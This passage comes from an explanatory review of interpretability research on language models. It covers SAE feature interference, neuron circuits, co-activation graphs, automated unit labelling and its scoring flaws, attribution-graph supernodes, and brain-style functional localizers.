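where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between their directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of tokens on which both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths on those tokens. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.5 but are active together on only one token in 10,000, with an average product of 10. Their interference is 0.0005. Two features with a cosine of only 0.1 that are active together on 20% of tokens, with the same average product, have an interference of 0.2, which is 400 times as large.

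In SAEs for Pythia-160M, the overlap between directions generally grew during training, while effective interference fell from an early peak. The SAEs separated features that are often active together, and the others overlapped. Two features can therefore be close on a map because they are rarely active together.

Interference is still substantial in trained SAEs. If two features each contribute a vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 between them, the squared length of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2·0.5 = 3, and the last term, the interaction, is a third of the total. In SAEs whose encoder and decoder directions can differ, as they can in most SAEs, such interactions made up 40% to 50% of the squared length of the reconstruction, counting positive and negative ones alike. Studying each feature separately misses these interactions. But Costa and Tolooshams don't claim that a large interaction is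 useful or harmful to the model, and their measure can't identify splitting or absorption.

### Neurons as units again

Neurons don't have most of these problems. They are part of the model, so they don't change with an SAE's seed or size and leave no reconstruction error. The usual objection to using neurons is that a model spreads each computation over too many of them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the output of an MLP layer, after its output weights have mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations, which have a privileged basis.

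They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should score "are" higher than "is". They chose the most important units using 300 pairs of sentences, then set all the others to their average activations and tested the remaining circuit on 40 new pairs. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's score difference that it preserves. If the difference is 4 points in the intact model, 3.6 in the circuit and 0 when every unit has its average value, the faithfulness is 0.9.

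Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the layers' outputs. With a better method for estimating each unit's importance, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, which is comparable to the number of SAE features needed. (A neuron counts twice if it matters at two token positions.)

They also traced how a version of the model trained to follow instructions names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 important neurons, they selected 23 whose written descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

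Neurons therefore look like a good default for tracing how MLP layers produce a particular answer. But many of them may still be polysemantic, and a few hundred are too many for a person to understand without grouping them. The residual stream has no neurons, so SAE features are still a reasonable choice there.

### Graphs of co-activation

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, drew graphs of units without training an SAE. They built a separate graph for each text by calculating the correlation between every pair of units in a layer as the model read the text, much as neuroscientists build networks from brain scans.

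These graphs contain a lot of information about how well the model predicts the text. In GPT-2, a linear probe on the graph explained 85% of the variance in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, compared with 40% for a linear probe on the activations. The graph's advantage may come partly from its size, because 768 units give it almost 590,000 entries. But probes still explained more than 60% of the variance using only the strongest 1% of the connections.

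Some units were hubs, with strong correlations to many others. In two Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 of the 50 main hubs were hubs for every text. Setting the top 1% of hubs in a middle layer to zero reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 45% to 70% in five models. Setting the same number of random units to zero reduced it by less than 1%.

The units that Zheng and colleagues call neurons are coordinates of the residual stream. Some of the hubs may be the outlying coordinates that models need for rescaling, in which case their importance would be little evidence of what they represent. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested whether the graphs divide into modules.

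The graph also depends on the choice of axes. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 9 and 1, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates that each have a variance of 5 and a correlation of 0.8. The graph now shows a strong connection between them, although such a rotation need not change what the model computes. Co-activation graphs are easier to justify for MLP neurons, because rotating those would generally change the computation.

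## Written descriptions of units and grouped nodes in circuit diagrams

A graph of units is of little use without labels, and large models have too many units for people to label by hand, so researchers often use one language model to describe the units of another. They also use the labels to simplify circuit diagrams, where one named group can stand for dozens of units.

### How a model writes and scores a label

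OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the standard method in 2023. The researchers recorded where each MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL was most active. GPT-4 then read the neuron's most strongly activating excerpts, five of them according to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), and wrote a short description of what they had in common. To score the description, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some new excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

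$$r=\frac{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)(p_t-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t(p_t-\bar p)^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation on token t, $p_t$ is the prediction, and a bar marks an average. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4. Predictions of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 5 score 1, because correlation ignores the overall scale. Predictions of 0, 0, 10, 10 and 0 score 0.41.

GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons, and most of the labels scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average score of 0.15, with lower scores in deeper layers. OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 and considered most of them uninteresting. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

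### A label that looks right and isn't

Even a high score can be misleading. Suppose a neuron is active on 50 of 10,000 tokens and GPT-4 labels it "years". The text contains 200 years, and the neuron is active on 40 of them:

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Anything else | 10 | 9,790 | 9,800 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The label covers 40 of the 50 activations, so its recall is 80%. But only 40 of the 200 years activate the neuron, so its precision is 20%. The neuron might respond to years of birth, for instance, rather than to all years. If its ten strongest activations all fall on years, a list of top examples will make the label look perfect, because the list omits the 160 years on which the neuron is inactive. Accuracy is also misleading, since the label is correct for 98.3% of all tokens. The F1 score, which combines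 precision and recall, is only 0.32.

A label can also be too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes labelling software, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop after don't" would have high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't". The label "stop" would cover both cases, giving it high recall, but its precision would be low because it also covers uses of "stop" that don't activate the feature.

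Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, explain why OpenAI's score tends to miss labels that are too broad. The score used five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of these excerpts. If 1% of excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The label would therefore usually get a perfect score, even though half of it is wrong.

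### Counterexamples and interventions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted the label, and the researchers checked whether these activated the neuron. They also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and checked whether those fitted the label.

The labels tested were among the best 0.6% by OpenAI's score. Their average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. About a third of the phrases that fitted a label did not activate its neuron, and half of the activating tokens didn't fit the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday in one sentence but not to Thursday in another. The recall figure may be slightly too low, since any activation above zero counted, however weak.

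Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's answers. For example, the model might correctly complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has when the prompt mentions 2000 should change the answer to 2001. They ran similar tests on groups of neurons with related labels, using tasks such as unit conversion, verb tense and naming capitals. Neurons chosen by their labels generally had no more effect than randomly chosen ones, although those labelled as responding to numbers did somewhat better.

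The labels were at least partly responsible for this. The researchers also chose equally large groups of neurons by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept, and these groups had much larger effects. The result therefore can't be explained only by a model spreading each concept over many neurons.

Labels for SAE features have similar problems. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled "web development instructions" on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Texts written to match that label did not activate the feature, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. In an informal check, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) converted some labels into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activations. About half of these labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad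 to varying degrees.

### Current methods and scores

Researchers now use several tests besides simulation, the name for OpenAI's original scoring method. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four:

| Test | What the scoring model does with the label |
|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts the activation of every token |
| Detection | decides whether a text activates the feature |
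| Fuzzing | decides whether the marked tokens in a text fit the label |
| Purity | rates how well texts fit, to see whether the strongest activations fall on those that do |

Average simulation scores for SAE features from Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the source of the text. Average detection scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.69, where guessing would give 0.5. The simulation scores are far above the 2023 score of 0.15, but the two studies used different units and texts.

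Scores for individual features were much less reliable than these averages. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same text collection, a feature that scored in the top ten on one draw was about as likely to be in the top ten on the next as a feature picked at random. This was true of every test except fuzzing, which was unreliable in other ways. For simulation in Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the type of SAE for less than 7%. A small difference in score is therefore weak evidence that one SAE is more interpretable than another.

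A high score may not require reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia for 500 features from GPT-2 small. The activating excerpts were 17 tokens long and nearly always had the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the labels. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software, but a rule that only counted the marks did almost as well as the middle-token rule.

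The language models showed little sign of using the position of the mark, though few test items could have revealed it. Chen also cut new excerpts at random positions to remove this clue. On these, the open model Llama-3.1-8B had an average simulation score of 0.194 with the correct labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. A commercial model scored 0.331 and 0.013 respectively. The labels therefore contain real information, even if the usual scores are a poor measure of how much.

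Averages can also hide which features have bad labels. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave a language model a feature's label and three texts, and asked it to rank the texts by how strongly they activate the feature. Guessing would give the right order about 17% of the time. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to the total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The gap is small, but the features with slightly worse labels are the ones a researcher is most likely to find in a circuit.

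### What activates a unit and what it causes

Most of these labels describe only what activates a unit. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the label "full stops" would fit either case. For the GPT-2 neurons that make years less likely, the label "years" could wrongly suggest that they make years more likely.

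Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, distinguish input-based tests of a description from output-based ones. A description can pass one kind of test and fail the other. An output-based test might artificially activate a feature and check whether the model's predictions change as the description implies.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two descriptions of each group of neurons, one of the earlier tokens that activate it and one of its effect on possible next tokens. Looking only at nearby text can miss both the activating tokens and the effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron with the largest effect on a prediction was at an earlier token.

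### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic published a method for drawing the computation behind a single prediction as an attribution graph. The method uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The transcoders' features replace the MLP neurons in a simplified copy of the model, called a replacement model.

The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible next tokens, and error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce. An edge from one node to another measures how much the first directly contributes to the second. For example, if a feature has a strength of 2 and each unit of strength adds 1.5 to the input of a later feature, the edge has a weight of 3. As *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains, the replacement model keeps the attention patterns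 fixed, which makes these contributions easy to add up. Because the patterns are fixed, the graph can't show why an attention head attended to a particular token.

A full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. They rank the nodes by their total influence on the output, through all paths, and keep the top nodes that together account for a chosen share of that influence, called the threshold. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that in graphs for the small model Gemma-2-2B, a threshold of 0.7 left about 585 features and one of 0.4 left 40 to 80.

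Researchers then merge features that seem to have the same role into named supernodes. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they might merge several features into "Texas" and several others into "say Austin". The result is a short, plausible explanation in which Dallas leads to Texas and Texas to Austin. Labelling one graph by hand can take one to two hours.

### How merging shapes the story

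Merging features can create a path that doesn't exist in the original graph. Suppose one Texas feature receives input from "Dallas" but has no effect on the answer, while another promotes "Austin" but receives input only from the word "state". No path leads from "Dallas" through either feature to "Austin". If a researcher merges the two features into one "Texas" node, the diagram will show a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin".

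Merging features can also hide opposing effects. If one feature adds 3 to the score of "Austin" and another subtracts 2, a supernode containing both appears to add 1. Arora and colleagues designed their automatic grouping to avoid this, though they still chose the number of groups themselves. Their method compares neurons by their inputs and their effects, then combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average gives 0.5. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method.

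Researchers also choose how finely to group features. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini sort features into supernodes using written descriptions of each feature. In the Dallas example, their instructions allow it to merge neighbouring southern states into one group but keep Texas separate, because Texas matters to the answer. This makes the diagram clearer, but it also builds the expected explanation into the grouping. On arithmetic prompts, the groups were too coarse to show the known steps of the calculation.

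Patel and colleagues compared their groups with those in 15 graphs that people had labelled. A language model read the description of a group and tried to pick out one of its features from ten, then to pick out five texts that activate its features from another ten:

| Who made the groups | Features grouped per graph | Feature test (chance 10%) | Text test (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
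| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 27 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 208 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The feature test favours GPT-5 mini because it formed its groups from the same kind of written descriptions that the test uses. The text test is fairer, and the automatic groups did about as well on it as the human ones.

Interventions provide better evidence. For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, the method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that supernode generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its strength made the correct answer more likely. The supernodes therefore affected the answer, at least in a task whose main steps were already known.

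### Replacement and completeness

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a different way to form supernodes. The method measures each feature on short test prompts, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and applies fixed rules to the tokens where the feature is strongest. For example, a later-layer feature that is usually strongest on "is", just before "Austin", goes into the supernode "Say (Austin)". The rules can hide ambiguity. One feature was strongest on "Dallas", "is" or "Texas" depending on the prompt, but its label was only "Texas".

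Over five prompts, the resulting subgraphs averaged about 0.54 on replacement and 0.83 on completeness. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens entirely through features. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. When a subgraph is scored, omitted features count as errors in both scores.

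Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score weights the output by 1 and the feature by 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8, or about 0.67. Completeness is higher because it includes partial credit for nodes that the graph only partly explains.

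The full graphs for the same five prompts averaged 0.70 and 0.90, so choosing a small set of features lost a moderate amount of influence. Both scores depend on which features the researcher keeps. They hardly change if the same features are grouped differently, and a diagram with badly chosen names could score just as well, so neither score is much help in judging the supernodes.

### What a report on labels should include

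Readers need to know how the researchers selected their units and examples, and the name of a software setting may not be enough. In Chen's tests of delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, the "center_examples" option did the opposite of what its name suggests. This option affects how excerpts are cut, which can determine whether a rule that ignores the label gets a high score.

The report should also give the share of units without a label. Van der Ben and colleagues required ten activating examples per feature, which excluded 51% of the features they could otherwise have tested in Apertus-8B, so an average score would have described only the remaining 49%. Circuit diagrams can omit an even larger share. The people who labelled the 15 graphs grouped about 34 features in each, while pruned graphs of that density contain roughly 585. Some of the ungrouped features respond only to punctuation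 or common words, but readers can't tell from the diagram that any of them exist.

Scores should come from examples that the labelling model hasn't seen. Chen found that delphi selected its examples for labelling and testing with the same random seed, so 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature had also been used to write its label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, which takes the labelling and test examples from different articles and includes texts that activate a similar feature but not the one being tested. These texts make it harder for an overly broad label to pass.

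Finally, readers need the raw examples, because a label can be wrong in ways they can't detect from any score. One feature in the Dallas graph had the automatic label "AssemblyCulture", which seems to have nothing to do with the question. Its strongest example was a Texas government document that mentioned both Texas and Austin.

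## Searching language models for brain-like networks

Researchers who label units start from a unit and ask what it does. Neuroscientists often start instead from an ability, such as understanding language, and look for the parts of the brain that support it. Several groups have tried this on language models and reported a "language network", units for mathematics and for reasoning about other people, and, in August 2026, a set of modules resembling those of the human brain. Their results conflict, largely because they chose different units and tested them in different ways.

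### How a functional localizer works

A functional localizer compares responses to two sets of stimuli that differ mainly in whether they engage the ability of interest. To find the brain's language network, researchers scan people while they read sentences and while they read lists of non-words, then keep the points that respond more strongly to the sentences. Both conditions involve looking at letters, so activity in visual areas mostly cancels out. The remaining points form regions, mainly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere, that respond only weakly to arithmetic and music. People with damage only to these regions have severe problems with language but can often still calculate and reason.

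*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) uses this network to define formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for a counterpart in language models with the same stimuli:

1. Run the model on 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and record every unit's activation at the end of each one.
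2. Test how consistently each unit is more active on the sentences.
3. Rank the units by this test and keep the top 1%, or a smaller share.
4. Set those units to zero, measure the loss of performance, and compare it with the loss from an equal number of random units.

The units here are the coordinates of the residual stream after each layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, which makes 131,072 units, so the top 1% contains 1,310. The test in step 2 is Welch's t-test:

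$$t=\frac{\bar a_S-\bar a_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S+s_N^2/n_N}}$$

Here $\bar a_S$ and $\bar a_N$ are the unit's average activations on sentences and non-words, $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations, and $n_S$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of stimuli. A unit that averages 5 on sentences and 4 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 2 on both, has a t-value of 5.5. A unit with much weaker activations, averaging 0.5 and 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2 on both, has a t-value of 11, so it ranks higher.

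Step 3 lists 1,310 units whatever the data look like. If no unit distinguished sentences from non-words, the list would contain the units that differed most by chance. The ablation in step 4 is therefore essential evidence.

The output also differs from a brain scan, where researchers can see whether the selected points form a patch. The result for a language model is only a list of layer and coordinate numbers, so researchers cannot look for a patch.

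### The reported language network

AlKhamissi and colleagues analysed 18 models, ten of which they used for the language ablations. They measured performance on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which test grammar, and GLUE, which tests language understanding more broadly. The table gives the average score over the three benchmarks for five of the models and for all ten together:

| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% removed | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
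|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Average of all ten | 73.3 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Removing the top 1% of units lowered scores by an average of 28 points, compared with about 2 for random units. On BLiMP, where a model must choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, Gemma-2B and Llama-2-13B fell to about 51%, close to chance. The damage is also obvious in the models' writing. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", an intact Mistral-7B produces the usual ending, while the ablated model repeats the word "fool".

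The selected units resembled the brain's language regions in some other ways. They responded more to new sentences than to scrambled words or non-words, and relatively little to equations or computer code. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the units to predict brain activity in people reading the same sentences. Very small sets of language units predicted this activity better than random sets of the same size, but with the top 1% of units the difference was not statistically significant in either of the two brain datasets.

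The models differ most from the brain in which abilities survive damage. A person with aphasia may still be able to do arithmetic, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input and so fails at any task posed in words. Neuroscientists use "language network" to mean a network that is necessary for language and largely unnecessary for other kinds of thought, and these ablations support only the claim that the units are necessary for language.

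### Could outliers explain the damage?

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that the result may have nothing to do with language. They suggest that a method based on differences in activation tends to select the outlying coordinates of the residual stream, and that models depend heavily on these coordinates. Setting them to zero would then damage the model whether or not it has a language network.

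The argument is stronger for the ablation than for the selection. A t-value doesn't depend on a unit's overall scale, because multiplying every activation by 20 scales its numerator and denominator equally. An outlier is therefore selected only if its activation differs consistently between sentences and non-words. But some outliers may well meet that condition, and ablating a handful would be enough to seriously harm the model.

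The random controls are inconclusive because they could look harmless simply by missing a critical outlier coordinate. Suppose one such coordinate stays large through all 32 layers of a model, so that it counts as 32 units. A random 1% of units has only a 27% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.99³²), and three random sets have a 38% chance of all missing them. In Gemma-2B, random ablation lowered scores by more than 9 points, compared with 0.5 to 3 in the other nine models, possibly because a random set included a critical coordinate. A fairer control would use random units with activations as large as those of the selected ones.

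### Mathematics and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for two other brain networks. The multiple demand network becomes more active as a task gets harder, so they contrasted hard sums such as 151 + 192 with easy ones such as 7 + 15. The theory-of-mind network is involved in reasoning about what other people think. Its localizer contrasts ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or other record.

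Removing the top 1% of units had the expected selective effect in three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for theory of mind. In Phi-3.5-Mini, removing the mathematics units lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 40% to 32%, while removing random units had little effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, either removal lowered accuracy from 49% to about 39%. On questions about false beliefs, removing that model's theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy from 82% to 77%, while removing random units lowered it to 47%.

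Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, followed this up by testing 11 language models and five vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. For each localizer, they zeroed the top 1%, the bottom 1% or a random 1% of units. They tested the models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three for mathematics, two of which include images.

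Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On the text-only mathematics benchmark, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing the top units or random ones. This result is surprising because Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least active during the task. It would be less surprising if they ranked units by the contrast between hard and easy sums, because the bottom units would then be those that respond more to easy sums than to hard ones.

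On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units selected by the mathematics localizer reduced performance more than removing those selected by the theory-of-mind localizer. This result is harder to explain away than the first, and it means the two lists of units don't separate mathematics from theory of mind.

The stimuli may be part of the problem. With only ten stories on each side, a truly selective unit is hard to pick out. In a model with 131,072 units, about 6,500 would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level even if none distinguished the stories, which is five times as many as the top 1% can hold. In the contrast between hard and easy sums, the hard sums also contain larger numbers, so a unit that responds to three-digit numbers could rank highly without taking part in any calculation.

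### Shared units for grammatical agreement

Localizers seem to work better when the two sets of stimuli are almost identical. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) contrasted grammatical sentences with versions that break one rule. They tested 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, with 1,000 sentence pairs per phenomenon, and kept the top 1% of residual-stream units.

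To check that the lists were reliable, they split each set of pairs in half and ran the localizer on both halves. The two lists shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance. When they took only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, the overlap fell to 1.03%. This is evidence that large activations alone do not put a unit on the list, because the same outliers would then have appeared in both halves regardless of the labels. The test does not show that zeroing the selected units is a fair measure of their importance.

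Removing the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on unseen pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. With mean ablation, the drop was also larger than for random units. But the size of the drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B to 0.8 in DeepSeek-7B, so the causal evidence is strong for some models and nearly absent for others.

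The main finding is that the lists for different types of agreement, where the form of one word depends on another, overlap more with each other than with lists for other grammatical phenomena. English has subject–verb agreement ("the keys are"), determiner–noun agreement ("these dishes") and anaphor agreement ("Katherine" with "herself"). A list for one type shared an average of 15% to 23% of its units with lists for the other types, but only 6% to 8% with lists for other phenomena. No unit in any model was on all 67 lists. The models therefore don't seem to have general grammar units, although they may have units for agreement.

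One control weakens this conclusion. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning of the sentences but kept them grammatical. The list of units that responded to these substitutions had a 13% overlap with the list of agreement units. That is slightly less than the overlap between different types of agreement, but more than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Some of the "agreement" units may therefore respond to unexpected words in general.

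The overlap partly extends across languages. In Gemma, English and Russian agreement shared about 10% of their units, compared with about 2% for English and Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more units for subject–verb agreement (correlation 0.46).

### Circuits for grammar and for other abilities

Hanna and colleagues looked for a language network without a localizer. They chose five tasks that mainly test the form of language, such as subject–verb agreement, and five that test other abilities expressed through language, such as naming a capital city or keeping track of objects in boxes. For each task, they found the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. They did this in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

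If these models had a single language network, the circuits for the formal tasks should overlap strongly with one another, but they barely overlapped. The median overlap between two formal circuits was 0.15, compared with 0.11 between a formal circuit and a functional one. Much of the overlap came from the MLP layers, all of which were in every circuit.

A different test gave more support to the idea. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the model's performance it preserved. The median score was 0.11 when both tasks were formal. When one was formal and the other functional, it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which task supplied the circuit. All these scores are low, but clustering the tasks by score put the five formal tasks in their own group.

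Overlap and performance on each other's tasks can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. If two circuits each contain 100 connections and share ten, their overlap is 10/190, or about 5%. Each circuit may still perform fairly well on the other's task if those ten connections account for most of the performance on both tasks.

### Attribution patching over 46 tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest claim for brain-like modules. The study examined MLP neurons in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families. Its 46 tasks cover four domains, each matched to a network in the human brain: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning.

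Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. In a social task, "Ali just won the competition" becomes "Ali just lost the competition", and the correct emotion changes from joyful to sad. Han and colleagues kept only pairs that the model answered correctly both times. They then used attribution patching, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the difference:

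$$\text{score}_i=\left(z_i^{orig}-z_i^{alt}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i^{orig}$ and $z_i^{alt}$ are the neuron's activations on the original and alternative prompts, and m is the lead of the original answer over the alternative one. The derivative measures how much m changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. If a neuron has activations of 3 and 1 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to m, its score is 1. A neuron whose activation differs by 10 between the prompts still scores 0 if m doesn't depend on it.

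The score estimates the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with its value on the alternative prompt. It assumes that this effect is linear in the activation, which is only approximately true. The method is fast because a single calculation covers every neuron, and these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million of them.

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. They measured the overlap between two tasks with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They then took the neurons for one task, replaced their activations while the model performed a different task, and recorded the drop in accuracy:

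| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All task pairs | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

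All six models showed the same pattern. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two accuracy drops was not statistically significant. Formal reasoning also has most of the weight in the overall averages, because its 20 tasks form 190 pairs, while the other three domains contain 100 between them. If each domain counted equally, the average drop within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

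Some tasks within a domain are very similar. The arithmetic tasks include the same kinds of problem in digits and in words, and three of the eight language tasks test determiner–noun agreement. High overlap between such tasks is expected and is weak evidence about whether arithmetic, logic and code share a module.

Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by their overlaps without using the domain labels. They compared these groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance. The index was 0.78, so the groups matched the domains well. But as with the lobes of SAE features, the researchers chose the number of clusters themselves, so the result doesn't show that four is the natural number of clusters.

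### How much overlap would chance produce?

An overlap of 3% between domains sounds small, and Han and colleagues describe the domains as using largely distinct neurons. Whether 3% is small depends on how much overlap random lists would have. If two lists each contain a random fraction f of the neurons, a neuron on one list has probability f of being on the other. The expected Jaccard index is then approximately

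$$J\approx\frac{f^2}{2f-f^2}=\frac{f}{2-f}$$

When each list contains a fraction f = 0.001 of the neurons, the expected Jaccard index for two random lists is 0.05%. In a model with 2 million neurons, each list contains 2,000, and two random lists share about two. A Jaccard index of 3.0% corresponds to about 117 shared neurons, and 12.9% to about 457. Lists from different domains, with an index of 3.0%, therefore share about 60 times as many neurons as random lists would, although about 94% of each list is not shared.

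Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with longer and shorter lists, which allows the same comparison at each length:

| Share of neurons kept | Within domains | Across domains | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

The separation between domains is clearest among the few most important neurons. With the top 5%, tasks in the same domain overlap only 1.4 times as much as tasks from different domains.

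The chance figures apply only if important neurons could be anywhere in the network, but Han and colleagues found that those for all four domains concentrate in the same middle-to-late layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance. If both lists were drawn at random from the same quarter of the network, the expected index would be four times as high, or 0.2%, and if they were drawn from the same tenth, it would be 0.5%. To reach 3%, both lists would have to come from the same 1.7% of the neurons, roughly one layer in these models. The neurons are spread much more widely than that, so concentration by layer can explain only a small part of the overlap between domains.

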